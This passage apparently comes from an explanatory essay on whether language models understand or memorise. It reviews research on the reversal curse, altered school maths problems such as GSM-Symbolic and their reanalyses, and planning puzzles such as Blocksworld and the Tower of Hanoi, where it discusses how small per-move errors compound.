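The failure disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 three worked examples followed by each invented fact, and asked it to reverse the fact. Models of every size scored 100%, except for one score of 96.67% from the smallest, which had 350 million weights.

When the sentence is in the prompt, the network can draw on every word of it while processing the question, so it can find the title and copy the name beside it. After training, the network no longer has the sentence, only a change in its weights that training shaped to produce the title from the name.

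*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared giving models information in the prompt with finetuning them on it. Some test sentences used nonsense words, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon", so that knowledge from earlier training could not help. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) cites this work for the general pattern that models can use information in the prompt flexibly but often cannot do the same with information learned in training.

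Users can often work around this problem easily. A chatbot that searches the web and adds a page about Mary Lee Pfeiffer to its prompt should be able to name her son, but it must first detect that it needs to search.

### When the answer is among the options

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, tested how much models had learned by using multiple-choice questions to put the missing name back into the prompt. They fine-tuned six open models on the invented people and asked for the name that went with a description, first as an open question and then with four names to choose from. Guessing would give 25% on the multiple-choice version.

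| Order in the training text | Open question: who fits this description? | The same question with four names to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.3% to 3.9% | 64.8% to 78.3% |
| Description first | 84.6% to 94.2% | 22.3% to 31.4% |

In the first row, models that could hardly ever produce the name could usually recognise it. The second row is much stranger, because these models answered the open question well but did no better than guessing when they were shown the correct name.

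Lin and colleagues attribute the results in both rows to the models' tendency to start from names. When they told models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the models nearly always began with a person's name, even when the question was about a description. A model trained with names first can go through the four names, recall what each person did, and find the match. A model trained with descriptions first cannot recall anything from a name, so this method fails, and the model does not switch to the method that worked without the options. When asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies", one such model wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed it and chose him, although its training text had named Uriah Hawthorne.

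Training for 20 passes through the data instead of 3 made no difference to the reversal curse. Adding practice questions with answers helped only with the people in those questions.

The researchers conclude that models can grasp that a name and a description belong to the same person, but lack backward recall. The first row supports this less strongly than they suggest, because a model can answer these questions using only forward recall. It can recall descriptions and compare them with the one in the question, which is already in its prompt. The second row is evidence against the idea that models store the whole fact and merely fail to express it.

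### Changing the text or the task

The problem comes from what the network has to predict, so one remedy is to train it to predict text in reverse too. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on ordinary text and on the same text backwards. When reversed, a sentence about Cruise's birth that ends with his mother's name starts with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and ends with "born was Cruise". They kept each name in its normal order because a model that learns "Pfeiffer Lee Mary" struggles to write the name forwards.

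Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights in this way on the invented people whose names had come before their descriptions raised its reverse score from 0% to as much as 99%. The gain was much smaller for real celebrities. Golovneva and colleagues trained a smaller model from scratch that, given ten tries, named the celebrity child of a given parent 10.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a model trained on ordinary text with the same computing power. The reversed text did little harm to other skills. The best version averaged 48.8% on standard tests, compared with 49.4% for the ordinary model.

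Training on reversed biographies also left a gap. Models could name a person from all six facts in a biography with about 99% accuracy, but their accuracy was about zero when they were given only the date of birth, which shows how closely such learning follows the text.

The same researchers argue that more text of the usual kind would not be enough, because most facts are rare and many appear only once, in one order. Well-known material has the same problem if people always write it in the same order. In March 2024 GPT-4 could give the line that follows "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there" in the American national anthem, but when asked which line comes before that following line, it gave the wrong one.

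Another remedy keeps the training text as it is but hides parts of it. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used GLM, a model that can train either by predicting the next token or by filling in blanks using the words on both sides. They could therefore change the training task without changing the model. The version with 2 billion weights scored 0% on reversed questions after next-token training and 88% after filling in blanks. A similar method raised the scores of Llama models from 0% to about 70%.

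That is good evidence that the training task is one cause. But the method made almost no difference when the description had come before the name in training and the model had to produce the description from the name. Lv and colleagues suggest that this is because many descriptions fit the same person, so a model that has learned the right one may still give another. The method also raised the score only from 5.3% to 6.5% on a different kind of reversal, in which a model is given the answer to a school mathematics problem and has to work out a missing number.

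Diffusion language models take filling in blanks further. They learn to restore hidden tokens anywhere in a text, and they write by starting with blanks and filling them in over several steps. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested one called LLaDA on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems, giving it one line and asking for the next or the previous one.

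| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| LLaDA 8B Instruct | 48.8% | 42.4% |

LLaDA's forward and backward scores are much closer together than GPT-4o's, but mostly because LLaDA is much worse at giving the next line. It beats GPT-4o by about eight points at giving the previous line. GPT-4o had far more training, though, so any win for LLaDA is notable.

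*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) kept ordinary next-token prediction and changed only the fine-tuning data. A model with a billion weights then answered 50% of reversed questions correctly, up from nearly zero. The paper also proves that a single-layer network can learn to reverse facts from such data, which counts against the common view that the failure is built into autoregressive models.

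### One fact or two

A model that answers in both directions may still hold two separate pieces of knowledge. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for signs of this in models trained to fill in blanks. They first changed the training so that it never hid the name the reversed question would ask for. Accuracy fell to 0% on all three data sets where they could try this. The models had needed training to produce that name from the rest of the sentence, and did not infer the reverse from the forward fact.

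The researchers then compared the networks' internal states when answering a question in each direction. If the two answers drew on one stored fact, the states should have been closer to each other than to those for unrelated facts, but they were far apart. A simple classifier also could not reliably distinguish a fact and its reverse from other pairs of facts. This suggests that the networks stored the two directions separately, although the models were fairly small and the classifier could detect only linear relationships. If so, these remedies improve understanding as measured by performance but leave the mechanism about as fragmented as before.

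*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) proposes that language models fail to reverse facts because they don't combine scattered information about a thing into one idea of it. Neuroscientists call the question of how a brain does this the binding problem. Wang and Sun trained standard networks on facts in which a single symbol stood for each person, so there were no names to read or write. The networks reversed new facts well, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means always ranking the right answer first. When each person had a two-part name, like a first name and a surname, accuracy was 0.0%.

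They give two reasons for the difference. The first is inconsistency. A network's lower layers recognise names in the input and its upper layers prepare names for the output, but nothing makes both use the same representation of a person.

The second is entanglement, meaning that a lesson about one person spills over to another. Suppose that the network represents two people as a and b, and recognises their names through patterns of activity α and β. One training step with penalty L and step size η then changes the first representation by

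Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

The first term is the correction intended for a. The second is the correction intended for b, and its size depends on α·β, the overlap between the two patterns. People with similar names tend to have overlapping patterns.

Wang and Sun tested these ideas by building networks designed to avoid the two faults. To address inconsistency, they used a design by LeCun in which the network predicts a representation of the next thing rather than its name. This network could reverse facts, but it did worse as they added layers or made more people share names, as the theory predicts. Adding a memory layer that kept similar names apart improved it considerably. These results support their diagnosis but do not yet offer a remedy for ordinary language models, because the researchers had to know in advance where in the network the representations would form, and the memory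 layer relied on each person having exactly one name.

### Where current models stand

Nearly all of these remedies come from experiments on models with 13 billion weights or fewer. Diffusion has come closest to practical use. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a project led by the Chinese company Ant Group, scaled it up to 100 billion weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not describe their training in enough detail for outsiders to tell whether they use reversed text or anything similar.

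GPT-4o scored 34.3% when asked for the previous line of a poem, so a leading commercial model still had a large gap between the two directions in August 2024. That result is too old to be a guide to the models of 2026. Asking one of them about Mary Lee Pfeiffer would not help much either. So many people have now written about the example that her name must often come before her son's in the training data. A useful test needs facts that appear in only one order in the training data, and these are hard to identify without access to it.

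### From failed recall to a lack of understanding

Marcus was right that GPT-4 had this fault, and it is a real failure of consistency. But his conclusion that such systems do not understand in any deep sense depends on the further assumption that a system that understands what a mother is can always get from her name to her son's. Knowing how the mother and son relations fit together is a different ability from recalling a particular name. GPT-3 could reverse facts when they were in the prompt, so the failure was mostly in recall.

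That success does not prove much about understanding, though, because a model given three worked examples could pass by finding the matching phrase and copying the words next to it. The results count most against the claim, which Hinton's argument needs, that predicting text well forces a network to build one coherent picture of the world. Next-token training on a fact stated in one direction improved the model's predictions in that direction but not in reverse.

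The reversal curse has less bearing on the danger he described. A system used to persuade a particular person can have the facts about that person in its prompt, where the direction in which each fact is stated hardly matters.

Defenders of the models can also point out that human memory favors one direction. Berglund and colleagues themselves note that people recite the alphabet more slowly backward and that many experiments have found backward recall harder than forward recall. Some psychologists think the two depend on different mechanisms. On this view, GPT-4o's trouble recalling the previous line of a poem looks quite human.

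The comparison is weaker for facts. Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can normally say who the first woman in space was, and the researchers knew of no human effect as stark as a score of zero. A person can also think about a sentence while reading it and may notice the reverse then, whereas a training update only adjusts the weights to fit the text. Berglund and colleagues did not test people on their invented celebrities. Teaching volunteers the same 30 facts in one order and asking for them in the other would show how much of the gap is unique to machines.

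## School mathematics problems with changed names, numbers and clauses

A model that answers a problem correctly may have worked it out or may have seen it before. Much of the argument over which is happening has centred on GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 school word problems released in 2021 that require only basic arithmetic. By 2024 the best models answered about 95% of its 1,319 test problems correctly.

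A model could reach that score by understanding the problems or, if they were in its training data, by memorising them. A third possibility, between these two, is that the model has learned from thousands of similar problems which operation usually goes with which phrase, so that it subtracts whenever it reads that some of the apples were bad. It could then solve many new problems without following what they are about. The original test cannot distinguish between these explanations, but altered problems can, because a memorised answer should be wrong when the numbers change, and a learned habit should produce a wrong answer when a familiar phrase is irrelevant to the problem.

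### Addition in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, kept the logic of familiar tasks and changed one of their conventions. Their simplest task was adding two-digit numbers. The left-hand digit counts tens in ordinary base 10, but in base 9 it counts nines, and there is no digit 9.

In base 9, 45 + 38 = 84. The last digits, 5 and 8, add up to thirteen, which is one nine plus four, so the last digit of the answer is 4 and 1 carries over. The first digit is then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. In base 10 the same digits would give 83. Someone who understands carrying in base 10 only has to carry at nine instead of ten.

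The researchers tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 1,000 sums in each of five bases, with and without the instruction to think step by step. They also checked whether it understood each base by asking which number follows a given one. In base 9, for example, 20 follows 18.

| Base | Sums correct, no instruction | Sums correct, step by step | Next number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 98.0% |
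| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 100.0% |

GPT-4 could usually count in base 9 but got most base-9 sums wrong. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which appear in far more text because programmers use them, even though base 9 is closer to base 10. If it used a general method of addition, its scores would not depend on how common each base is.

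Even so, 38.6% is far too high to come from guessing, because a random two-digit or three-digit number would almost never be right. In Wu and colleagues' other tasks, which included chess with the knights and bishops swapped and a version of the programming language Python that counts positions from 1 instead of 0, GPT-4 also did clearly worse under the changed rules but usually better than chance. The models that were best at the ordinary tasks were mostly best at the altered ones too. The researchers concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

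One objection is that people also slow down and make mistakes when a convention changes. The researchers accepted this but supposed, without testing anyone, that people could get the answers right if they had enough time. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap, but the improvement levelled off with a large gap left in bases 9, 11 and 16. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4 had merely misunderstood the task.

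These results are from the version of GPT-4 in use when Hinton said it could do simple reasoning. They support him if he meant that it could sometimes reason. They also show how much his impression would have depended on whether he picked a familiar kind of problem.

### New problems from old ones

The most direct check for memorised answers is to write new problems. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a set that matches GSM8K in style and difficulty, and did not release it to other researchers. Several families of models did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, so memorised answers had inflated some GSM8K scores. The strongest models showed little difference between the two sets, so memorisation did not explain their high scores.

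Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, a study from Apple, used templates to produce many versions of the same problem. One of their problems is about a phone booth where a call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. A 60-minute call costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. If the first t minutes cost p dollars each and the rest cost q dollars each, a call of T minutes costs

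tp + (T − t)q

The researchers made templates from 100 GSM8K test problems. A program can fill in new values, swap names, foods or currencies, and calculate the new answer. Each template has conditions that keep the problem sensible, such as numbers that divide exactly when the answer has to be whole. The researchers generated 50 versions of each problem, which gave them 50 tests of 100 problems.

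They then made the problems longer. In the version with one added clause, the price of the phone call falls again after 25 minutes, to $0.30 a minute. The call now costs 10 × 0.60 + 15 × 0.50 + 35 × 0.30 = $24. Another clause takes 25% off any bill above $10, which brings the cost down to $18. In a further set of problems, they added a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | One added clause | Two added clauses | Irrelevant remark |
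|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Google's Gemma 2 27B are fairly small open models, while the two o1 models are OpenAI's early reasoning-trained ones.

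Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. They pointed out that accuracy fell faster as they added clauses, although the number of steps grew at a steady rate. When they fine-tuned a small model, Phi-3.5, on 10,000 problems with one added clause, it got slightly better at such problems and worse at problems with two added clauses.

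This is fair evidence about the small models, but length had almost no effect on the best model tested, o1-preview, which scored 94.0% with two added clauses and 92.7% with none. So whatever made the smaller models do worse on longer problems was not a limit on language models in general.

### Whether new names and numbers lower scores

For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was on the high side of the model's range of scores on the new versions. The researchers took this as a hint of contamination. They also stressed how much each model's score varied from one set of 100 problems to another. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores were about 15 percentage points apart.

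Scores on so few problems should vary a good deal by chance. Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1% on the new versions. If it had an independent 82.1% chance of solving each problem, its scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. The actual figure was 3.4, so the spread was no wider than chance would produce. The variation is still meaningful, because the researchers set the model to always choose the most probable next token. It did not pick tokens at random, so the changes to names and numbers must have caused its answers to go from right to wrong.

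Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) that several of the study's findings were not statistically significant. They objected mainly that the Apple researchers had treated the score on the 100 original problems as exact. A model that would get 88% of such problems right in the long run could easily score anywhere from about 82% to 94% on a sample of 100. Phi-3.5-mini's drop from 88.0% to 82.1% is within that range.

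In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results were not significant under those assumptions, but rejected the assumptions. They argued that anyone who truly understands a problem should solve it every time, whatever names it uses. They wrote that people vary very little on such simple questions, although they had not measured this. Their standard is reasonable if understanding means consistency, and the models failed to meet it. But inconsistent answers do not show that the original problems had leaked into the training data, which is what comparing the two averages was meant to test.

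*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran the test on 20 of the open models. Its statistical model allows some templates to be harder than others and compares each new version with its original. Only 8 of the 20 open models showed a significant change.

They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers, despite the Apple team's efforts to keep the ranges similar. They measured this by adding up the logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem:

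γ = Σ log₁₀ n

A problem containing 44 and 58 has a γ of about 3.4, and one containing 144 and 158 has a γ of about 4.4. Once Długosz and colleagues allowed for this difference, the change was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated the problem and reported that Gemma 2 9B did 98.9% of its individual calculations correctly on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. Errors accumulate over several steps, so if a problem takes four calculations, these rates imply that arithmetic slips would spoil 4.3% of answers on the old problems and 6.6% on the new ones. The difference accounts for about 2 of the 8 points that the model lost. It is far too small to explain the model's fall to 41.8% when two clauses were added.

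For five of the eight affected models, the difference between original and new problems was no longer significant with any of four other instruction formats, two of which asked for a short computer program instead of a written solution. A model that had simply memorised the original answers should still have done better on the original problems in at least some of these formats.

The reanalysis also has limits. A real effect may not reach significance with only 100 problems, and the researchers left out OpenAI's models, the added clauses and the irrelevant remarks. However, the agreement among 21 models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were all tested on the same 100 original problems. If those problems had easier numbers, nearly every model would do better on them without having memorised any.

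The published results also probably contain a copying error. Llama 3 8B and its instruction-trained version have the same average (74.6%) and spread (2.94 points) on the changed problems, even though one scored 61% on the original problems and the other 74%. Four other pairs of models have matching averages and spreads. The duplicates do not affect the figures for GPT-4o, whose score fell by 0.1 points when the names and numbers changed.

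### Five small kiwis

The irrelevant remarks lowered accuracy far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, though five of those are slightly undersized. The question is how many he has altogether.

The size of a kiwi doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones from Sunday's total and answered 185. We would expect this mistake from a system that has learned to subtract when a problem says that some of the fruit is different. Freda Shi and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that irrelevant sentences make models worse at GSM8K problems, but here even strong models lost a lot of accuracy. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and o1-preview from 92.7% to 77.4%.

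Mirzadeh and colleagues also put eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt, with different numbers and without the irrelevant remark, so a model had only to follow the examples. The examples made little difference to some models, and the researchers took this as a sign of a deeper fault. But other models that were worse at ordinary problems improved a lot, so examples could reduce the fault in some cases.

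Nearly every number in a school problem is there for a reason, so a solver may reasonably assume that a remark should affect the answer. This may excuse some of the models' mistakes, depending on the remark. One problem asks how much more 10 loaves at $9 each cost than 10 muffins at $3 each, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60. Both o1 models subtracted the donated items first and answered $39, but the word "if" suggests that the donation matters, and a careful person might have done the same.

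The defence fails for a problem in which Liam buys school supplies that now cost $291. The problem asks how much he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year because of inflation. o1-preview answered $261.90, which is last year's price and is wrong on any reading of the question. In the kiwi problem, too, a small kiwi still seems to count as a kiwi.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tested the defence on newer models. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant remarks, so the post used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new remarks, which yielded 945 usable problems. These produced almost the same drop as Apple had reported. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each remark was irrelevant, and approved only 117. It rejected, for example, a remark that three of a basketball player's baskets had turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which could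 change his total. It approved a remark about a discount on purchases of 50 or more anchors, in a problem where the customer buys fewer.

On the approved problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 percentage points, and none of the losses was statistically distinguishable from zero. The post concludes that Apple's findings no longer describe the best models. But the GPT-4o it tested was the August 2024 version, which predates Apple's paper. If a model that old can also ignore truly irrelevant remarks, the results suggest that Apple's test was largely at fault, and they provide little evidence that models have improved.

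This result calls for caution. A language model chose which problems to keep, and it may have rejected the remarks that mislead language models, leaving only easy problems. Another model did the same sorting and approved 36% of the remarks instead of 12%, so their selections of irrelevant remarks often differed, although the drops were indistinguishable from zero on the second selection too. The sample is also small. With 117 problems and accuracy around 95%, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, so the test could easily miss a real loss of 2 or 3 points.

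People would be better judges than GPT-5.5, and their own answers to the problems could provide the human comparison that both studies lack. Mirzadeh and colleagues say what a schoolchild with real understanding would do, and *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* says what a reasonable solver would do, but neither study tested people on the problems. Song and colleagues discuss distraction by irrelevant information alongside biases that models seem to share with people, which is a reason not to assume that people would score 100%. If twelve-year-olds often answered 185 to the kiwi problem, the same answer from a model would be little evidence of a difference between models and people.

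### Changes that break the method

Changing the names and numbers in a problem does not change how to solve it, so a model can pass by applying a learned method without checking that it fits. MATH-Perturb, a 2025 test, addresses this by altering competition-style mathematics problems so that the original method still works on some versions and fails on others.

Changing a single number in a quadratic equation can leave the method of solving it intact or make that method fail. To solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0, a pupil looks for two whole numbers that multiply to 6 and add up to 5, and finds 2 and 3. If the 6 becomes a 4, the same method gives 1 and 4. If it becomes a 5, no such whole numbers exist, and the pupil has to notice this and use the quadratic formula.

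Models, including o1-mini, did markedly worse on problems where the original method no longer worked. They sometimes applied the old method anyway, which resembles their error on the kiwi problem. But difficulty may explain some of the drop, because a problem that defeats the usual method is often harder for everyone. The fairest comparison would be with equally difficult, unfamiliar problems that do not resemble well-known ones. If models did better on those, it would suggest that the resemblance itself misleads them.

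This kind of error has outlasted the weaknesses that made GSM-Symbolic famous. Claude Opus 4.6 handled the approved remarks in school problems, but it was also one of the models in the Princeton riddle study, and as a group those models did badly on the altered riddles without extended reasoning. School arithmetic is now too easy to reveal much about such models. Their remaining mistakes are more likely on questions that closely resemble a famous one but need a different answer.

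## Planning puzzles made longer: Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi

Besides changing a problem's wording or numbers, researchers can test whether a model has learned a method or memorized examples by keeping the rule the same and making the problem longer. A pupil who can multiply three-digit numbers on paper can also multiply five-digit ones, because the steps are the same. Similarly, a model that has learned the rule should keep succeeding as the number of steps grows, while one that relies on similar worked examples should fail when it has none to draw on. But a model that knows the rule could still make a mistake somewhere in a thousand steps, and much of the argument over these tests is about whether models fail because they don't know the rule or because they make mistakes applying it.

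### Long multiplication

GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time when Dziri, Lu and colleagues tested it for *Faith and Fate* (2023). Its accuracy fell to almost zero as the numbers got longer. The same thing happened with logic puzzles about who lives in which house and with a task of choosing numbers from a list.

Too little training was one possible reason, so the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when its training examples included the full working. The researchers kept training it long after its scores had levelled off to see whether it would suddenly learn the general method, as Nanda's small network did with clock addition, but it did not. This was a weak test because GPT-3 made only about 60 passes through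 the data, while Nanda's network needed around 10,000.

The written working was also a poor guide to how the model got its answers. When it multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size left out of training, 82.3% of its correct answers followed working that contained at least one mistake. The calculations needed for the problems the models got right had appeared more often in the training data than those needed for the problems they got wrong. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of familiar calculations. This is well supported for the fine-tuned GPT-3, whose training problems the researchers chose, but it is a guess for GPT-4 because they could not search its training data.

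### Blocksworld in disguise

Unlike multiplication, which has a fixed procedure, Blocksworld requires the solver to find a plan that turns one arrangement of stacked blocks into another by moving one top block at a time. Kambhampati's group included it in PlanBench, a set of planning tests first published in 2022. They also wrote Mystery Blocksworld, a disguised version that keeps the same problems but changes the words that describe them.

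Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested a range of models on both versions. Each version has 600 problems, which involve three to five blocks and need plans of 2 to 16 steps. They added a third version that used random strings of characters, in case the older disguise had leaked into training data. The table shows how many problems each system solved without a worked example.

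| System | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | not reported |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |
| Fast Downward | 600 | 600 | 600 |

Fast Downward is a conventional planning program that took about a quarter of a second per problem.

GPT-4 solved 35% of the plain problems and almost none of the disguised ones, which is the pattern Kambhampati had predicted for a system that retrieves plans. The disguise would confuse people too, but GPT-4 still solved only about 10% when the researchers told it what each disguised term stood for. Language models are good at translating between equivalent descriptions, so a model that could combine that skill with its skill at plain Blocksworld should have scored close to 35%.

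OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained to reason, came out eighteen months after GPT-4. It solved 98% of the plain problems and more than half of the disguised ones. Kambhampati's group had described earlier models as "approximate retrievers" and now called o1 an "approximate reasoner". This was a substantial concession from a sceptic who had made a precise prediction, and it supports Hinton's forecast of fast improvement more than his claim about GPT-4 itself.

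The new model was still unreliable. On 110 plain problems that needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved only 23.6%, mostly the shorter ones. OpenAI seems to have capped how much this early version could reason, which may have lowered the score. When the researchers made the goal impossible, o1-preview recognised this in 27% of cases and produced a full, necessarily wrong plan in 54%. It also cost $42.12 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up from the same group, reports that o1 did better when a separate program checked its plans, an arrangement Kambhampati had recommended for earlier models.

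### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple, some of whom had worked on GSM-Symbolic, published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the best-known attempt to find out where the new reasoning models fail. They wanted problems with adjustable difficulty and solutions that a program could check step by step. They distrusted the usual mathematics tests, partly because models scored lower on the 2025 edition of an American school competition than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants scored higher in 2025. Questions from the 2024 edition may have leaked into the models' training data.

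| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space, by sliding or jumping forwards | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
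| Blocks World | Rearrange n stacked blocks | Grows roughly in line with n |

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its extended thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model trained on R1's output. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A solution did not have to be the shortest, but any illegal move made it a failure.

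On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Long reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but both kinds of model scored zero on hard ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude with extended thinking was almost perfect with five disks, which takes 31 moves, and the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. In River Crossing, they mostly failed with three pairs, usually making a mistake around the fourth move.

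The reasoning models wrote more as puzzles got harder, but near the point of collapse they wrote less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. This drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. When the researchers put a procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out, the collapse still came at about the same number of disks. The result was similar for Checker Jumping. The researchers concluded that these models had not developed reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

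### Which criticisms held up

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) was the quickest well-known reply, appearing the same month. Lawsen credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. The paper's strongest point is that Apple tested some River Crossing puzzles that have no solution and marked every answer to them as a failure. Mathematicians had already shown that a boat holding three people cannot take six or more pairs across under the puzzle's rules, so a model that correctly said there was no solution would have scored zero.

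Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases in a revised version. They replied that their finding stood because the models already failed with three pairs, where a solution exists. That fairly defends the claim that these models failed, but the result no longer shows a gradual loss of ability as the puzzle grows.

Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room or cut their answers short to save space. A Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so 12 disks need roughly 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000, which is over the limit of 64,000. But eight disks need only about 2,550. Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that the models had stopped early, since some had written that they would leave out the remaining moves. Apple's records of the first wrong move suggest that this was not the main cause. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came after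 40 or 50 of the 255 moves, and stopping early does not explain an illegal move.

The last reply was that the models could solve the Tower of Hanoi by writing a program. Asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen admitted that there were too few trials for firm statistics. Apple's researchers answered that a mathematics teacher who sets an integral wants to see whether the student understands it, and learns nothing about that if software solves it. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the models wrote the program themselves. A better objection is that the program appears in many programming textbooks and tutorials, so a model could produce it from memory. The test therefore shows that the models could produce the solution method, but not that they could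 have worked it out.

Apple's experiment with supplied procedures also has a weakness. The Tower of Hanoi procedure determines every move, but a model that can already write it from memory gains little from reading it. The researchers used Checker Jumping to answer this objection, since models are less familiar with it. But the procedure they supplied for that puzzle is a general search, in which the solver tries every legal move, backs up after a dead end, and has to find the right sequence itself. So the Checker Jumping result is poor evidence that models cannot follow a given list of steps.

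*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model had to give only a few moves at a time, so output length was no longer a limit, but it still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly. This rules out output length as the main cause of failure, but solving eight disks takes at least 255 moves, and the model can make a mistake on any of them even when it works in short batches.

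The River Crossing results were very different. When tested only on solvable puzzles, Gemini succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which can take about 200 moves. It also had little trouble with the two-person boat, which Apple had used for three pairs. The hardest puzzle was five pairs with a three-person boat, which very few sequences of crossings solve. Shojaee and colleagues had based their defence on failures at the three-pair puzzle, but those failures seem to have been specific to particular models.

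### How small errors add up

To move n disks in the Tower of Hanoi, a solver must move the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones back on top of it. If T(n) is the number of moves, then

T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1

The Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 moves for one to five disks. If a model gets each move right with the same probability and never recovers from a mistake, its chance of solving the puzzle is that probability raised to the power of the number of moves.

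| Disks | Moves | 99% accurate per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 4% |

A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would therefore solve the ten-disk puzzle about a third of the time and the 15-disk puzzle almost never. Its score would collapse even though its accuracy per move stayed the same.

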